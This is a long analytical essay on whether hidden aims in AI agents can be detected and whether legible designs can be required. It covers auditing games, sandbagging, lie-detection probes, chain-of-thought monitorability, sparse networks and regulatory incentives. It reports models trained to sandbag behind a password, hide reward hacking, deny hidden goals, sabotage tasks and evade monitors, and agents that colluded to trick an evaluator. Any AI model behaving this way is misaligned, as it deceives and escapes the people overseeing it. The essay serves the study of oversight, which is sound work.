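In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then gave four teams differing access to it. Three of the teams found this objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). One method the teams used was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often recognise. The result shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but one model and four teams are too few to establish how often auditors miss one or how much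 internal access helped.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the auditors' task harder. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged (hid their abilities during a test) unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest. The red team could also give models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three honest models, so a peer that relied on their verdict would have trusted only the other sandbagger. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

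Training on a single correct answer brought out the sandbaggers' full ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. It would not help Alice much, because she is worried about theft rather than hidden ability, and training a copy of the assistant doesn't change the one that Bobble runs.

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison, covering 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models. The behaviours include inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The audit was repeated 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

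| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes openings for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper model that gets the audited model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper model that supplies raw text for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

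The second row shows the worst of the white-box tools. Others helped on the easiest models, where the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with an explicit penalty for confessing, the white-box tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No white-box tool did better overall than the three black-box tools in the table.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Models under the honesty treatment often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads. When the auditor examined a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

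Even with the most successful tool, the auditor missed 42% of the hidden behaviours, well above Alice's limit of 24%. The comparison is rough, though. The auditor's job was easier than Alice's because it knew that every model was hiding something and had ten guesses, but it also had to name the behaviour, while Alice can turn away an assistant on a general suspicion. The experiment also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no honest models.

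### Probes that look for lies

A probe can check a model's answer for signs that the model believes the opposite. Testing such a probe requires models that hold the beliefs they deny. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models that reason openly about a hidden belief or habit but deny it in their answers. One believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked.

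Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 50%. With half of all assistants deceptive and 5% false alarms, Alice's limit corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 86%.

When a prompt told models to lie, two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the models' answers to unrelated questions had median scores of 81% to 85%. On the 13 trained models, their scores fell to between 50% and 65%. A language model that read the reasoning text scored 82%, but this overstates its ability because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The language model would have less evidence to use if an agent's reasoning text were less faithful.

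In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) reported much better results for probes. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Their larger probes also combine information from many layers of the network and many words of text.

The researchers first looked for sabotage. Agents worked on ordinary computing tasks, and some also had instructions to do a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores for each.

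The measure here is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 50%.

| | Best probe | Best monitor that read only the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 sabotage scenarios) | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena (628 computing tasks) | 98.0% | 97.6% |

When false alarms have to be rare, the probe's advantage over the monitor is larger than it looks. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than the monitor did.

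If Alice could run such a probe while the assistant works, she could block a suspicious transfer before it goes through, and she would not have to assume that the assistant behaves the same way after an inspection as during it. But false alarms add up over a long task. If each step has a 1% false alarm rate and errors at different steps are independent, an honest assistant has a 39% chance of triggering at least one alarm in 50 steps. To keep that chance near 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.1%.

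Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested lies that nobody could recognise from the conversation alone. They took eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and asked each about goals it had and goals it didn't have. The models denied having any of them. On five models, the probe distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC of between 90.4% and 99.7%. It scored 81% and 83% on the two models with beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% on a model that underperforms in mathematics.

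The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials with 2% false alarms. A miss rate of 6% would meet Alice's requirement even if 80% of assistants were deceptive.

The same model behaves normally towards free users. When they asked about the Bird Labs goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's persona for free users may in some sense believe it has no such goal. This is a serious gap for Alice, because a probe could miss an assistant that steals only when a large sum is at stake. If she tests it in a sandbox with small sums, the part of it that would steal isn't active.

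The two papers disagree partly because they used different measures. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold for calling an answer a lie, while AUROC doesn't. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, one probe had a balanced accuracy of 52% but an AUROC of 75%, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was in the wrong place. They also reran an influential earlier study that reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. When they corrected an error in how that study set its threshold, the share caught fell to 73.2%.

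Hollinsworth and colleagues set the Bird Labs threshold using denials they knew to be honest. Alice has no such set of denials from Bobble's assistant, but she could try to approximate one by asking it about absurd goals it almost certainly lacks.

### Why white-box tools win some comparisons and lose others

How well inspection works depends heavily on the task. In *AuditBench*, the auditor has to find an unknown behaviour, whereas the probe in *Telling FIBS* only has to check a denial about a goal already named. Alice has a specific worry, so her situation is closer to the one in *Telling FIBS*. An inspector who wants to know whether an agent has any harmful aim at all has a harder task, closer to the one in *AuditBench*.

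Legibility requires forecasting, which is a different task again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary use of language models and tested which changes to the prompt stopped them. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in only one of 30.

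They then asked a second model to predict whether a given change would alter the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including the sparse autoencoder, did not improve its predictions, though all three had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and it stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Alice needs this kind of connection to know what an assistant would do with $100,000.

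The access also differed in that Karvonen and colleagues let the predicting model read activations but not change them or rerun the model, because a predictor that could rerun the model would simply try the change. A peer with permission to run the agent can try it, and a complete investigation of one behaviour cost only $1 to $2. White-box tools are therefore most valuable for situations that the peer can't stage convincingly. Changing activations can also reveal what ordinary tests miss, as when *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) found substantial bias in cases where a black-box test showed little.

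Even "black-box" access can exceed what a peer would get. The best tools in *AuditBench* require control over how the conversation is presented to the model, including the ability to write the start of its replies. An owner can prevent this by offering only a chat window.

Whether internal access seems to help also depends on the strength of the black-box method used for comparison. On the easiest *AuditBench* models, white-box tools beat plain chat but not the helper models. In *Telling FIBS*, the probes were compared with monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Some of the strongest commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests, so they weren't fully tested. On the hidden-goal models, a much simpler method did about as well as the best probe. The inspector asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the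 probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie. This method's median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, and it requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

Black-box results can also change with details that seem minor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used an auditing model to tempt other models into cheating on impossible coding tasks. A panel of models rated the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor had a real codebase, the average rating in one pairing of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When it had records of the target's earlier behaviour, the rating in another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. The summary of a related test produced most of this increase without any records. The auditor's instructions can therefore make the same model look fairly safe or quite dishonest, although the researchers found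 no consistent effect for the other two behaviours they tested.

How easily inspection finds a behaviour also depends on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give models the same quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts. Although they adjusted the training so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often, white-box tools found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others. The tools often did worse when the quirk came from data mixed into the model's normal training, and worse still when one model had learned it by imitating another. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, but the result suggests that many experiments have made white-box inspection look easier than it would be for aims that arise in ordinary training.

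### The lack of reliable labels

A miss rate is only as reliable as the labels that separate deceptive models from honest ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers don't yet have the clear examples they need, partly because models may treat a staged scenario as fiction.

One problem is distinguishing strategic deception from learned habit. A model that gives wrong answers to any user called Alice may have learned to respond to the name that way, without representing what she will believe. In that case, a detector of deceptive intent should not flag the model, but an experimenter who had labelled it deceptive would count that as a miss.

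A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity so firmly that they doubted it was lying. An experimenter who compared its answer with the truth would record a lie, even though the model may only have been mistaken.

Cooney and colleagues relied on the reasoning text because models that reveal their intentions there are easier to label. But a detector that passes this test may recognise only deception that the model puts into words. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead asked whether a model knowingly states something false, which still requires judging its beliefs, though not its intentions. They argue that the probe's score of 63% on the mathematics model may not mean the probe failed, because the model may not believe it has the goal when asked. The score rose to 93% once the conversation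 contained an example of the behaviour. This supports their explanation, but it also shows how hard it is to tell whether the detector failed or the label was wrong.

The distinction between habit and strategy matters to Alice only because she needs to know whether a detector would catch both, and she can't learn that from tests that mix them.

### From human auditors to an equal peer

The human auditors in these games were generally more capable than the models they examined, could work for days and had the cooperation of the models' owners. A peer faces an agent about as capable as itself, which may have more complicated internals. But the peer can run thousands of tests in the time a person takes to read one transcript, and it can focus on the one action that would hurt it.

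Cost may not be the main obstacle to finding hidden aims. The sandbagging audit took 240 person-hours for five models, and the auditors reached the wrong conclusion about most of them. At an assumed $100 an hour, the audit would have cost $4,800 per model, less than the $7,000 Alice would pay to inspect Bobble's assistant.

*Telling FIBS* provides some direct evidence about equally capable peers, because each of its three largest agents also monitored its own transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe flagged more sabotage than the agent reading its own transcripts in both sets of tasks. A peer would therefore gain from seeing activations, even if it understood the agent's actions as well as the agent did.

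In the repeated games of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, both sides used Kimi K2 and could read the program the other had submitted in the previous round. Agents instructed to deceive did not earn substantially more than their opponents. This may mean that their opponents detected the deception, or only that the agents were poor at deceiving. The deceptive agents also had to write their strategies as ordinary code, which is much easier to read than a neural network.

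Miss rates measured on models that don't resist inspection may be too low for an agent that does, because it can adapt to whatever the inspector looks for. Human audits are therefore better evidence of which methods are worth a peer's attention than of how often those methods will fail. Failed audits are also more informative than successful ones. If people with the weights and several weeks of working time can't find a hidden behaviour, a peer that sees only part of a similar agent has little reason to trust an inspection that finds nothing. When people do find the behaviour, a peer can expect to find it too only if it has similar access and can use it as well as they did.

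## Whether legible architectures can be imposed or rewarded

Inspectors miss many hidden aims in present language models partly because nobody designed those models for inspection. Besides improving inspection, one could make the models easier to read. Developers might find readable designs they are willing to use, peers and customers might reward developers for using such designs, or lawmakers might require them.

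### Removing most of a network's connections

Ordinary neural networks are *dense*, meaning that almost all their weights are nonzero. Each unit influences many others and often takes part in several unrelated tasks, which makes its role hard to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

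They then gave the models 20 small tasks in Python code, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a part of the network that can still do the task when every other unit is frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same general performance. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

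The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, a component that copies information from earlier positions uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to pick the matching closing mark.

A second circuit, which counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the text so far, shows what a peer gains from this. Gao and colleagues read the mechanism and correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Nobody had tried such inputs before. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Alice would like to make this kind of prediction about Bobble's assistant.

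According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than a dense model of comparable ability, and they expect the method never to produce frontier models. Suppose Bobble has to use a sparse, readable assistant to earn its $25,000 from Alice. If a dense assistant would use $25 of computation on her account, a sparse one would use between $2,500 and $25,000, and at the upper end Bobble would make no profit. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and readability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

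### How much of a sparse model people can read

A circuit explains one task at a time. If Alice fears a hidden trigger, she needs to know what the remaining weights do on every input. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in this way:

1. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most.
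2. A language model proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program.
3. They restored the weight only where a rule applied. A good rule undoes at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The rule may not apply to more than half of the text, since otherwise "always" would pass.
4. They repeated the third step on ten pieces of new text.

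| | Weights with a rule that fits the original text | Weights with a rule that reliably fits new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are zero, since these need no explanation. Sparsity makes a large difference. The share of weights with reliable rules is over six times as high in the sparse story model as in the dense one. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. The models are also tiny, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. A peer trying to rule out a trigger in such a model would still have most of the work left to do.

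Making an existing model sparse may take less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that reorganises a dense model into simpler pathways while trying to preserve its performance. In GPT-2, a small model, the components that mattered most for two tasks overlapped by only 40% to 50% between the dense and sparse versions. The paper describes this as expected, because the extra training is meant to change the computation. A peer that inspects the sparse version therefore learns little about the dense one, so the inspection is useful only if the owner deploys the sparse version.

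Gao and colleagues have also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they altered the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest building bridges only for a narrow but important set of cases, such as deception. This could take far less compute, but Alice would have to check that the sparse model describes the dense one faithfully.

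### Building named concepts into the model

The company Guide Labs claims that a language model can be made readable with little sacrifice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that passes its computation through a layer of labelled concepts just before it chooses each word. An automated system extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled the training text with them.

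In an ordinary model, the last layer produces a list of numbers *h*, and each possible next word *y* has its own list *W*ᵧ. The word's score is the product *h* · *W*ᵧ. Steerling-8B builds *h* as a sum, *h* = *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ + *r*, where each *c* comes from one labelled concept and *r* is whatever the labels don't capture. The score then splits exactly into

*c*₁ · *W*ᵧ + … + *c*ₙ · *W*ᵧ + *r* · *W*ᵧ.

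Suppose the word that starts a transfer has a score of 4, of which 2.5 comes from a concept labelled "instruction from the owner" and 0.5 from *r*. Alice can see these contributions, and she can remove the concept knowing in advance that the score will fall to 1.5.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computation in training. Adding the concept layer reduced efficiency by a small amount that stayed constant across a thousandfold range of computation, and the model's concepts matched their labels better as it grew. These results all come from the model's developer, and 8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

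A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match the labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't affect its decisions. The sum partly answers this, because each concept's contribution to the score is real. But the sum covers only the last step. The layers below are an ordinary network, and Alice can't see how they determine which concepts are activated. The sum also doesn't show that a concept carries only what its label says. If a concept labelled "the customer's interest" leads to a recommendation of the shares that Bobble's friends are selling, she can see that the decision passed through that concept, but not why.

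### Training for answers that others can check

Developers can also keep a network's architecture and train it to write answers that a weaker reader can verify. In a *prover-verifier game*, a prover writes solutions to problems and a weaker verifier judges whether they are correct. In 2024, OpenAI researchers used school mathematics problems to train a prover in two roles, a helpful one that writes correct solutions the verifier will accept and a sneaky one that writes wrong solutions to fool it. They retrained the verifier against both. The verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

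A mathematical solution is right or wrong regardless of its author's intent, so the reader only needs to be able to check the answer. Alice can't check a promise about future conduct this way, because the assistant hasn't yet made the transfer she would need to check. The method helps her only if she can turn her question into one with a checkable answer, as when Bobble supplies a proof with its code. The experiment also produced a better deceiver as well as a better explainer, which matters if an owner can choose which to deploy.

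### Peers that reward what they can verify

An owner has a reason to invest in making its agent legible if the agent's peers require legibility, as DupocBot does. Critch and colleagues point out that such programs cooperate with legible agents, including those that reward legibility in others. A few DupocBots could therefore have a strong effect on a whole population.

Whether an agent gains from being readable depends on how many of its peers verify. Suppose a share *v* of the peers it meets cooperate only with agents they can verify, while the rest treat all agents alike. With the payoffs used so far, a readable agent gets 2 from each verifying peer and an unreadable one gets at most 0, so being readable adds at least 2*v* to the average payoff per meeting. If being readable also lowers the payoff by 0.5 per meeting, the agent is certain to gain overall when more than a quarter of its peers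 verify, but it loses when hardly any do.

Below that share, owners have little reason to build readable agents, and a peer that verifies will find few agents to cooperate with. Either someone has to go first at a loss, or a large buyer has to require verification in all its dealings at once. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem the conditions under which a population containing DupocBots will come to consist entirely of agents that reward legible cooperation. The theory also assumes that agents can be made readable at a bearable cost. The work on sparse networks casts doubt on that assumption for all but small agents.

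### Developers who try to keep reasoning readable

The chain of thought is the readable part of a large language model that developers most want to keep. Its *monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can infer something about the model's behaviour from that reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this depends on the monitor as well as the model.

OpenAI published a set of monitorability evaluations in 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of them, describes three types:

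- *Intervention* evaluations add an outside influence to a question, such as a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that it affected the answer.
- *Process* evaluations ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps that a task requires, for instance the theorems needed for a physics problem.
- *Outcome-property* evaluations ask whether the monitor can predict some property of the final response from the reasoning alone.

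One of the measures is calculated by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it passes, then taking the square root. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and passes 40% of harmless ones scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%, while one that flags everything scores zero.

*Learning to Be Monitored* warns that another of the 2025 measures can rise without any improvement in detection, because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer in 60 of 100 runs, but would have given it in 30 of those 60 without the hint. If the monitor flags 20 of the 30 answers the hint caused and 10 of the other 30, it has flagged 50% of the 60. After further training, it might flag 15 of the answers the hint caused and 24 of the others, which raises the share to 65% even though it catches fewer of the answers the hint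 caused.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning contains. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

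OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. This is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, fewer flags could also mean that the reasoning reveals less. Astra's greater control over its reasoning is harder to interpret, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relation between control and monitorability varies with the kind of control and the evaluation.

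OpenAI calls keeping its models monitorable a core goal of its research and devotes resources to it. The company says that monitoring all of Astra's outside work with tools takes significant computation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it writes that it tests monitorability during training and before deployment, and that its safety requirements as a whole slow its releases. But a voluntary goal has to compete with a developer's other goals, and OpenAI still released Astra, a less monitorable model that was good enough to sell.

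The model's design may have had the same effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run their intermediate values through the same layers several times, so they can compute more between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If competitors adopt the technique and extend it, models might eventually reason without writing anything that people can follow.

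Training can also spoil a readable trace by accident. If training rewards a trace for its content, the model may learn to write what earns the reward instead of what drives its behaviour. OpenAI therefore tries to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could nonetheless see it in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI looked for damage to monitorability and presented evidence against it, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. So even a developer that wants to keep the trace accurate can make this mistake, and a peer outside the company could not notice it.

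### Laws that grant access

Current rules mostly govern who may inspect a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to request access to them through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider can comply by handing over a dense network with hundreds of billions of weights, even if nobody at the Commission can work out what the network will do.

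Voluntary arrangements have the same limit. The White House accord of September 2026, signed by OpenAI and five other technology companies, provides for outside auditors but has no legal force. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and presented this as part of its commitments under the accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

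Assessors nevertheless get considerable access. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from different stages of training, and may question the researchers responsible. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

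One claim Apollo will assess is that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, which depends on how legible that reasoning is. If Apollo finds that monitors could miss it, Apollo would report this, but the agreement would not require OpenAI to build a more legible model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes a little further, arguing that developers should have to write structured, evidence-based safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such a document could rely on sandboxing and behavioural tests, leaving the model as opaque as before.

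A rule about legibility would have to specify a result. For example, a regulator could plant hidden aims in copies of a model and require that independent inspectors find 90% of them with at most 5% false alarms. Developers could then choose their own methods, and nobody would have to define a "readable architecture" in law. But planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise in ordinary training, and a developer under pressure to pass might build a decoy for the inspectors.

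### What it takes to deter opacity

Whether developers would obey such a rule depends on what opacity is worth to them. In the following illustration, two developers each have a revenue of 100 before any of these effects:

- A legible design costs its owner 10.
- Each opaque design costs both developers 8, because accidents and distrust hurt the whole industry.
- If only one developer is opaque, its product is more capable and takes 5 in revenue from the other.

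Developer 1's result comes first.

| | Developer 2 is legible | Developer 2 is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 is legible | 90, 90 | 77, 97 |
| Developer 1 is opaque | 97, 77 | 84, 84 |

A developer gains 7 by choosing opacity, whatever the other developer does. Both therefore choose it and end up with 84 instead of 90, which makes this another Prisoner's Dilemma. A penalty for opacity changes the outcome if its size times the chance of incurring it exceeds 7.

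| Penalty for opacity | Deters if the chance of punishment is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | never |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 50 | 14% |

The first row matches the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover. In this example, a fine of that size would be worth paying even if it were certain. The Act also imposes it for refusing access rather than for having an unreadable system. A penalty of 20 could represent losing a market that provides a fifth of the developer's revenue. A regulator or a large group of customers might be able to threaten that.

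If inspectors wrongly fail one legible design in ten, a developer that obeys the rule also faces an expected loss. With a penalty of 20, inspectors would then have to catch 45% of opaque designs, instead of 35%, to deter developers from building them. The chance of punishment also depends on what the rule forbids. It is easy to see that a company has refused access, but proving that a model is illegible, or that a readable account of it is a decoy, takes the kind of inspection that now often fails.

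### Legible to whom?

A rule that requires only that an agent be "legible" doesn't specify who must be able to read it. With a search limit of a billion characters, for example, DupocBot's proofs could run to about 200,000 pages, by Critch and colleagues' estimate. Another program could check a proof of that length, but no person would read it.

Suppose a bank has two AI agents check each other's trades. Each gains if both keep quiet about the other's violations, and each is tempted to report the other. The base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with silence as the cooperative move, and the bank wants the agents to defect. What happens depends on who can read them:

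| | The bank can't read the agents | The bank can read the agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can't read each other | each reports the other | each reports the other, and the bank can confirm why |
| The agents can read each other | they can commit to silence | they can commit to silence, but the bank can see this and replace them |

The dangerous case is when the agents understand each other but the bank understands neither. The same properties that made readable code a solution for Alice and Bobble then work against the people who depend on the agents. Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency with this case in mind, treating the information each program receives as something a designer can control. They conclude that safety methods in which AI systems debate or oversee one another should limit that information.

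They also mention the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to the reports they cite, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others, although this seemed irrational for them individually. The incidents show that agents can collude to a striking degree, but not that reading each other's internals made this possible, since the agents could also exchange messages.

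A legal duty can therefore do harm if it makes agents legible to the wrong reader. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it, but it also lets every other agent study it, and agents may make better use of the weights. Giving auditors confidential access avoids this, but it doesn't help a peer like Alice unless the auditors publish what she needs to know. If agents check each other, a rule should require them to be legible to people but limit what they can read of one another. If agents trade with each other, mutual legibility is useful, but the people affected by the trades also need to be able to read the agents, because otherwise two sellers could use it to fix prices.

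Rewards from peers raise the same problem less obviously. If agents reward whatever they can verify easily, owners will build agents that are easy for machines to verify, but the rewards will give owners no reason to choose designs that people can follow.

### When rivals stay opaque

If a government can require only one of the two developers in the example to be legible, that developer's revenue falls from 84 to 77, while its opaque rival's rises from 84 to 97. If customers keep moving to the more capable product, a growing share of AI use will involve opaque models, and the rule may have the opposite of its intended effect. The legible developer may also be at a disadvantage in any direct conflict, because a rival that can read its agents can predict their moves and copy their methods. Letting only a regulator read the agents would reduce this disadvantage, but not the loss of revenue.

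Supporters of a rule can reply that the two developers together earn 174 when one is legible and 168 when neither is. The whole gain goes to the rival, so the objection is to how the earnings are divided, not to legibility itself. A government could compensate the bound developer by paying it 7. The example also leaves out business that only a legible agent can win, like Bobble's with Alice. If such customers brought a legible developer an extra 8, it would choose legibility without a rule, even against an opaque rival.

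Waiting for rivals also has a drawback, because each opaque design makes the next one easier to justify. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", other companies might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. In the example, a standard that binds both developers raises each from 84 to 90, so both have reason to want one. But each would still gain 7 by breaking it, so a standard without inspection and penalties would probably not last.

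The cost of a legible design matters most in the example. At 10, developers choose it only if there is a substantial penalty or subsidy, but below 3 they choose it without either, because the harm that an opaque design does to its own developer outweighs the savings and the captured revenue. If sparse networks remain a hundred times more expensive, a general duty to use them would amount to a ban on capable models, and governments are unlikely to impose it while rivals refuse. If Guide Labs' results hold for much larger models, the case for a general rule becomes far stronger, though it would guarantee only the partial reading that a concept layer allows.

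A narrower rule could reduce the burden now by requiring a legible delegate only for certain actions, such as moving money, releasing a password or firing a weapon. Decisions that take judgement would remain a problem, because the rule would have to either exempt the network that makes them or impose the full burden of making it readable.
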